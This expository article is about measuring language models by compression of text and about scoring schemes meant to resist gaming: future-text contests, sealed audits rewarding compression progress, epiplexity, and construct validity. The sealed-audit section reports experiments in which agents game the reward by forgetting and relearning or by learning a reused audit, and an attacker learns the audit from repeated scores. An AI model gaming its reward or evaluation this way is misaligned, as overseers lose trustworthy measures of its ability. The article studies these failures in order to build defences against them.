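Another model invented 151 puzzles, and 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B. Across twelve models, difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79. Measuring difficulty by the hint alone gave −0.78, so running time, which distinguishes Kt from Kolmogorov complexity, added almost nothing to the correlation here. Even measuring difficulty by the improbability of the visible series, without a hint, gave −0.68.

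The most useful finding is that the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not saturate the test. Its success rate fell below one in three at about 190 bits, and the hardest puzzle was at 380. A small model had therefore graded puzzles that a much stronger one could not solve. But there were few puzzles in that upper range, and the grades depend on which model assigns them. The smaller Qwen3-8B rated many of the same puzzles harder, and it could not confirm an answer for many of the hard ones.

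## Proposals for scores that are harder to game

A harder puzzle test takes longer to saturate, but developers can still train for it. Other proposals still score prediction but change the conditions to block particular ways of gaming the score.

### Predicting edits that nobody has written yet

The Hutter Prize prevents memorising by counting the program's size in the score, which also rules out large models. Gwern's *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes ignoring size and testing programs on text written after they are submitted, which they cannot have memorised. Entrants would train on everything published so far and submit a frozen program. The organisers would then run it, with a fixed amount of computing, on the changes editors make to Wikipedia over the following month, excluding vandalism and edit wars.

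Every entrant would also see the current champion's forecast for each token before predicting it. The score is the number of bits an entrant saves compared with the champion. Suppose the new edits contain three words that are hard to predict:

| New word | Champion | A copies the champion | B uses only its own model | C combines both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was" in place of "is" after a death | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 1 bit |
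| An updated population figure | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A new minister's surname | 6 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Total | 9 bits | 9 bits | 8 bits | 6 bits |
| New bits | | 0 | 1 | 3 |

B has information about the minister that the champion lacks, but it loses most of the credit because it has not learned how editors record a death. C gets full credit without having to relearn that. An entrant can also limit the risk of trusting its own model by starting with half its weight on the champion's forecasts and half on its own. It then gives the whole month's text at least half the probability that the champion does, so it finishes at most one bit behind.

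Future text is predictable enough for such a contest to make sense. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan (2024) built models that predicted later documents in a collection from earlier ones. These beat strong models that ignored time.

The contest would still count all bits equally. This may matter more as the champion improves, because its remaining errors could be mostly about trivial details, such as how bots rearrange tables. Entrants could also edit Wikipedia themselves, adding unusual but true sentences to which their programs give a high probability. A vandalism filter would probably let these edits through.

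Gwern expects model size to help less than usual, because a larger model that only repeats the champion's forecasts earns nothing. But the limit applies only to running a program, so a company with a large training budget would still have an advantage.

### A running test on new text

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) is an existing, simpler version of future-text testing. It regularly collects newly published text and measures how well base models compress it. The July 2026 collection has 7,000 samples in 14 categories, including news, fiction, code and scientific papers. The best of 80 models, Gemma-4-31B, could compress the text to an average of 6.00% of its original size, or 0.48 bits per byte.

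Tan and colleagues don't claim that contamination is impossible, despite the name. Developers may not say exactly when their training data end, and copies of a text can circulate before its official publication. Each collection also becomes less reliable over time, because new models may train on it. Gwern's contest avoids these problems by freezing the programs before anyone writes the test.

Models with recent training data also have an advantage on new text. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) compared two generations of Meta's models on BBC news. LLaMA and Llama-2 did about equally well on articles from October 2017 to January 2020. LLaMA did sharply worse on later articles, while Llama-2 held steady until its own training data ended in September 2022. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on this month's news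 by training it on last month's, without making it better at anything else. Gwern's contest reduces this advantage, since every entrant can use the same recent text and the champion's forecasts.

### Rewarding improvement on a sealed test

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made a different suggestion for programs that learn continuously and choose what to learn from, which is to reward them for "compression progress", meaning any improvement in their predictions. A program rewarded for finding surprises could watch random noise forever, but one rewarded for progress should stop watching because noise offers no lasting progress.

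Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out when this reward can be trusted. They measure progress on a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent can't choose, change or inspect. If L(t) is the agent's log loss on the audit after step t, then

reward at step t = L(t − 1) − L(t)

Suppose the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.7, back up to 1.9, and down to 1.6. The rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.4, exactly the fall from 2.0 to 1.6. Every loss between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum always "telescopes" to

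total reward = L(0) − L(T)

where T is the last step. The agent can't collect more reward than it has earned in lower audit loss, however many steps it takes.

A real audit has a limited number of items, so the measured loss differs somewhat from the true average loss on that kind of data. If the difference is at most Δ for every model that the agent could become, then

total measured reward ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

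because only the first and last measurements remain in the sum. For a list of N models drawn up before anyone sees the audit, with losses between 0 and R and n independent audit items, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ (2n))

With R = 4.6 nats, 1,000 models, 512 items and δ = 0.05, the measured reward could exceed the true improvement by as much as 0.94 nats. Reducing that to 0.001 nats would require an audit of about 450 million items. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this bound, but it is still hard to guarantee the tiny gains that decide a contest like Parameter Golf. A large neural network also has far more than 1,000 possible states, and if it can memorise the audit, Δ is so large that the guarantee is worthless.

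Mittal and Gupta deliberately broke each condition in experiments with small models:

| Broken condition | Apparent progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is paid for gains but not charged for losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
| The agent is tested on its own stream of examples | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| The agent trains directly on a reused audit | 2.39 | −1.50 |

In the first case, the agent can earn without limit by repeatedly forgetting and relearning the same thing.

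An attacker who sees only the scores can also learn to game an audit. An attacker with 8,000 tries against 200 items made apparent progress exceed true progress by 3.24, about twice the permitted 1.64, in all 20 runs. Scoring each try on a fresh sample of items reduced the excess to 1.37. Rounding the scores, releasing a score only when it clearly beats the previous best, or releasing just one score each reduced it to zero. These defences also give honest entrants less feedback.

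The reward brought only a small practical benefit. Mittal and Gupta used it to choose what a model should train on from 24 families of grid puzzles and 8 sources of pure noise. Noise made up 22% of the model's training, compared with 50% when the reward was for prediction error. The model filled in 38.7% of the relevant squares correctly with this reward and 37.6% when its sources were chosen at random.

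The guarantee covers only the link between the reward and the audit score, not whether the audit measures intelligence. Mittal and Gupta say their result doesn't certify that an audit captures everything its users care about. In one test, they rescaled a model's confidence, which changed its log loss without changing any of its answers. An agent could earn a genuine reward this way. The telescoping sum also works for any number, even a meaningless one. If the scorer accepted probabilities that add up to more than one, as some Parameter Golf entries did, the rewards would still add up exactly to the improvement in an invalid score.

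### Counting structure instead of all the bits

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to separate what a learner can learn from data from what will always look random to it. They start with description length, but consider only programs that run within a time limit T. Let P* be the program that gives the shortest total description of data X:

P* minimises |P| + E[log2 (1 ÷ P(X))]

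where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible data. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is |P*|, the part of the total that describes the structure. The rest is the time-bounded entropy, which describes what P* can't predict. The Hutter Prize adds two similar quantities together, whereas epiplexity keeps them apart.

In one experiment, networks had to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of black and white cells that changes according to a fixed rule:

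| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, which makes simple repeating patterns | Falls quickly, then stops | Low | Low |
| 30, which makes patterns that look random | Hardly falls | Low | High |
| 54, which makes complex but partly regular patterns | Keeps falling slowly | High | Medium |

All three rules are equally short, and a computer with enough time could run them, so rule 30 looks like noise only because of the time limit.

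Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a network's training. The simpler method subtracts the final loss from the loss on each new piece of text and adds up the differences. Suppose a network reads four batches of a million tokens each, with losses of 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 bits per token, and its final loss is 3. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0, or 3.5 million bits. A more rigorous method takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives smaller estimates but a similar ranking of datasets.

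The best argument for separating the two quantities comes from a chess experiment. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the position first. The position-first format is harder because the network has to work out how the game reached that position, and it gave both higher loss and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the networks trained on it solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, so a developer who chose the format by loss would have chosen the worse one.

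Finzi and colleagues also found more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and the least in small photographs, where over 99% of the information was random detail. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images does.

To see whether the measure survives optimisation, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, made it the target. Their program, EpiSelect, repeatedly predicts which source of training text will add the most epiplexity and draws more from it. The table gives average accuracy over ten tests and three training runs:

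| Choice of training text | 124 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO, an earlier selection method | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

Accuracy still rose with epiplexity under this much optimisation. But EpiSelect beat ADO by only half a point at the larger size and hardly at all at the smaller one. Su and colleagues had also switched to a different text collection because, on the original one, a model trained only on the largest source beat ADO.

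Stronger optimisation could exploit the way epiplexity is estimated. If the network in the example learned more slowly, with losses of 5, 4.5, 4 and 3, the estimate would rise from 3.5 to 4.5 million bits, even though the final loss would be the same. The definition rules this out by requiring the shortest total description, but in practice someone has to tune the training honestly.

Even exact epiplexity can count useless structure. Suppose a dataset repeatedly includes entries from a fixed phone book with a million random seven-digit numbers. The best program would store the book, which adds about 23 million bits to the epiplexity, but learning those numbers would help with almost nothing else. Finzi and colleagues accept that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

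*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) presents a related case. Dataset A had highly regular background text and few clues to a hidden rule, while dataset B had simpler background text and many clues. A compression score ranked A first in all three runs, but in two of them the network trained on B was better at applying the rule to unfamiliar text. The experiment is weak evidence against epiplexity itself, because Li's score was essentially low validation loss, and loss and epiplexity gave opposite rankings in the chess experiment.

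Epiplexity is also mainly a property of data. It can help developers choose training text, but it doesn't rank two finished models.

### What would show that a score measures intelligence?

Psychologists have long had to justify tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They do this by collecting several kinds of evidence for construct validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes:

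- Content: the test covers the whole property, not just the part that is easy to measure.
- Criterion: scores agree with some outside sign of the property.
- Convergent: scores agree with tests of related properties.
- Discriminant: scores do not agree with tests of unrelated properties.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed fitting such evidence into a "nomological network", a theory of how the property relates to other properties and to things people can observe. The theory makes predictions that could be false. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends this approach for language models, partly because it doesn't require settling whether abilities such as reasoning really exist inside them.

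BPB has plenty of convergent evidence but poor discriminant evidence, because model size and the amount of training could explain its agreement with benchmarks. *Position* (2025) raises the same objection to IntelliBench, an imaginary test of general intelligence supported only by its agreement with other benchmarks. The objection also applies to Tan and colleagues' results. Across their 80 models, better compression of technical text went with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation −0.88), but a curve based only on the number of weights explained 91.5% of the variation in overall compression.

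Such gaps are common. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers from six leading conferences.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
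| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. Some of the percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers that they checked twice.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Applied to a BPB score on web text, they give mixed results:

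| Recommendation | BPB on web text |
|---|---|
| Define the property | Prediction has an exact definition, but people disagree about what intelligence is |
| Measure only that property | Memory, spelling, page layout and the tokenizer also affect the score |
| Use a representative sample | Web text is easy to collect, but may not represent the situations that require intelligence |
| Explain the limits of reused data | enwik9 dates from 2006 and is still in use |
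| Prepare for contamination | Future text helps, while a fixed public test invites leaks |
| Use statistics | Long texts reduce sampling error, but luck in training can exceed the gap between two entries |
| Analyse the errors | A single total hides which tokens account for a gain |
| Justify the claim | Correlations with benchmarks support it, but model size may explain much of them |

Bean and colleagues also advise measuring the parts of a complex property separately, and Tan and colleagues' data show why. After Tan and colleagues removed the overall trend across models, models that did unusually well on scientific papers tended to do unusually well on code too, and the same was true of news and fiction. Performance on code was almost unrelated to performance on news. An average can therefore depend heavily on the mix of texts. Falcon3-7B compresses mathematics papers to 6.52% of their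 size, close to Llama-3.1-8B's 6.36%, but it compresses encyclopedia articles in other languages to only 12.74%, against Llama's 7.45%. That category accounts for nearly half of the gap in their overall scores.

Bean and colleagues, for example, judge GSM8K to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more support for treating it as a test of logical reasoning. Similarly, BPB is a good measure of how well a model predicts a certain kind of text, but calling it a measure of intelligence requires evidence from outside the score.

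### Choosing between the proposals

| Proposal | Cost | Secrecy needed | Remaining ways to game it | What a good result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future edits with the champion's forecasts | Running every entry each month | None, because the test doesn't exist yet | Making the predicted edits, or predicting trivial ones | The program adds information about future edits |
| Sealed audit | A very large test, if small gains matter | The test itself and most of the feedback | Leaks, or learning the test from repeated scores | The model really predicts the audit text better |
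| Epiplexity | A well-tuned training run for each dataset | None | Slow training, or data full of useless facts | The learner extracted a lot of structure |
| Validity study | Experts, many models and several kinds of test | Some unpublished questions | Reporting only favourable evidence | The score tracks the intended property |

Testing models on text written after they are finished seems the best defence against memorising, because waiting a month for new text is easier than keeping a test secret for years. Such a test can also serve as a sealed audit if the organisers hold back detailed scores until a round ends. Neither new text nor a sealed audit makes the bits being scored more relevant to intelligence. Key-token perplexity and the inductive-bias probe come closer to measuring a narrow property, but someone has to decide in advance which tokens or rules matter.

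A validity study of existing models can't fully answer the question either, since developers didn't build most of them to minimize BPB. A more direct test would ask several teams to lower BPB on future text as far as they can with the same training data and computing power. Independent researchers would choose a varied set of tasks beforehand and keep them secret. If the models with the lowest BPB also did best on those tasks, that would be much stronger evidence for BPB than another correlation across public models.
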